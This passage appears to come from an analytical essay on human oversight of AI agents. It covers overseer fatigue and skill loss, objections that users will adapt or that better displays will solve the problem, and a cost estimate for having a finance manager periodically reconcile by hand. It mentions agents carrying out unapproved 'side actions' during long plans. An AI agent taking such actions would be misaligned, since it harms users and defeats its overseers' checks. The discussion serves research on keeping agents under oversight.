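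The first part of this argument has good support, including the habituation of Anthropic's testers and older research on automation. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner. It includes developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Neither measured whether people had become worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop a "potential" one. Researchers could test the argument directly by following overseers for a year and counting how many planted side actions they caught each month.

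Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They also dispute the claim that better displays will solve the problem, because even a clear display depends on an alert reader and cannot cure the fatigue of a long session. The small gains in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trial fit this argument.

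A more practical objection is that people use agents to save time, and Passi and Singh concede that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action. Mitchell and colleagues, including Passi, don't ask for exhaustive review. They would have people approve only the decisions that need human judgement, review related changes together, and leave routine checks to software.

Their proposal that users regularly do the work without AI conflicts more with saving time. Suppose the finance manager reconciles one month a year by hand, which takes six hours and costs $360 at $60 an hour. If 1 run in 1,000 has a side action that costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, the other 11 monthly runs have an expected loss of about $55 a year. Even if the practice made the manager catch every side action in time, it would cost more than six times what it saved. For a manager who oversees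 500 such runs a year, the expected loss is $2,500, so the same six hours of practice would recover their cost if they raised the share of side actions caught in time by about 14 percentage points.
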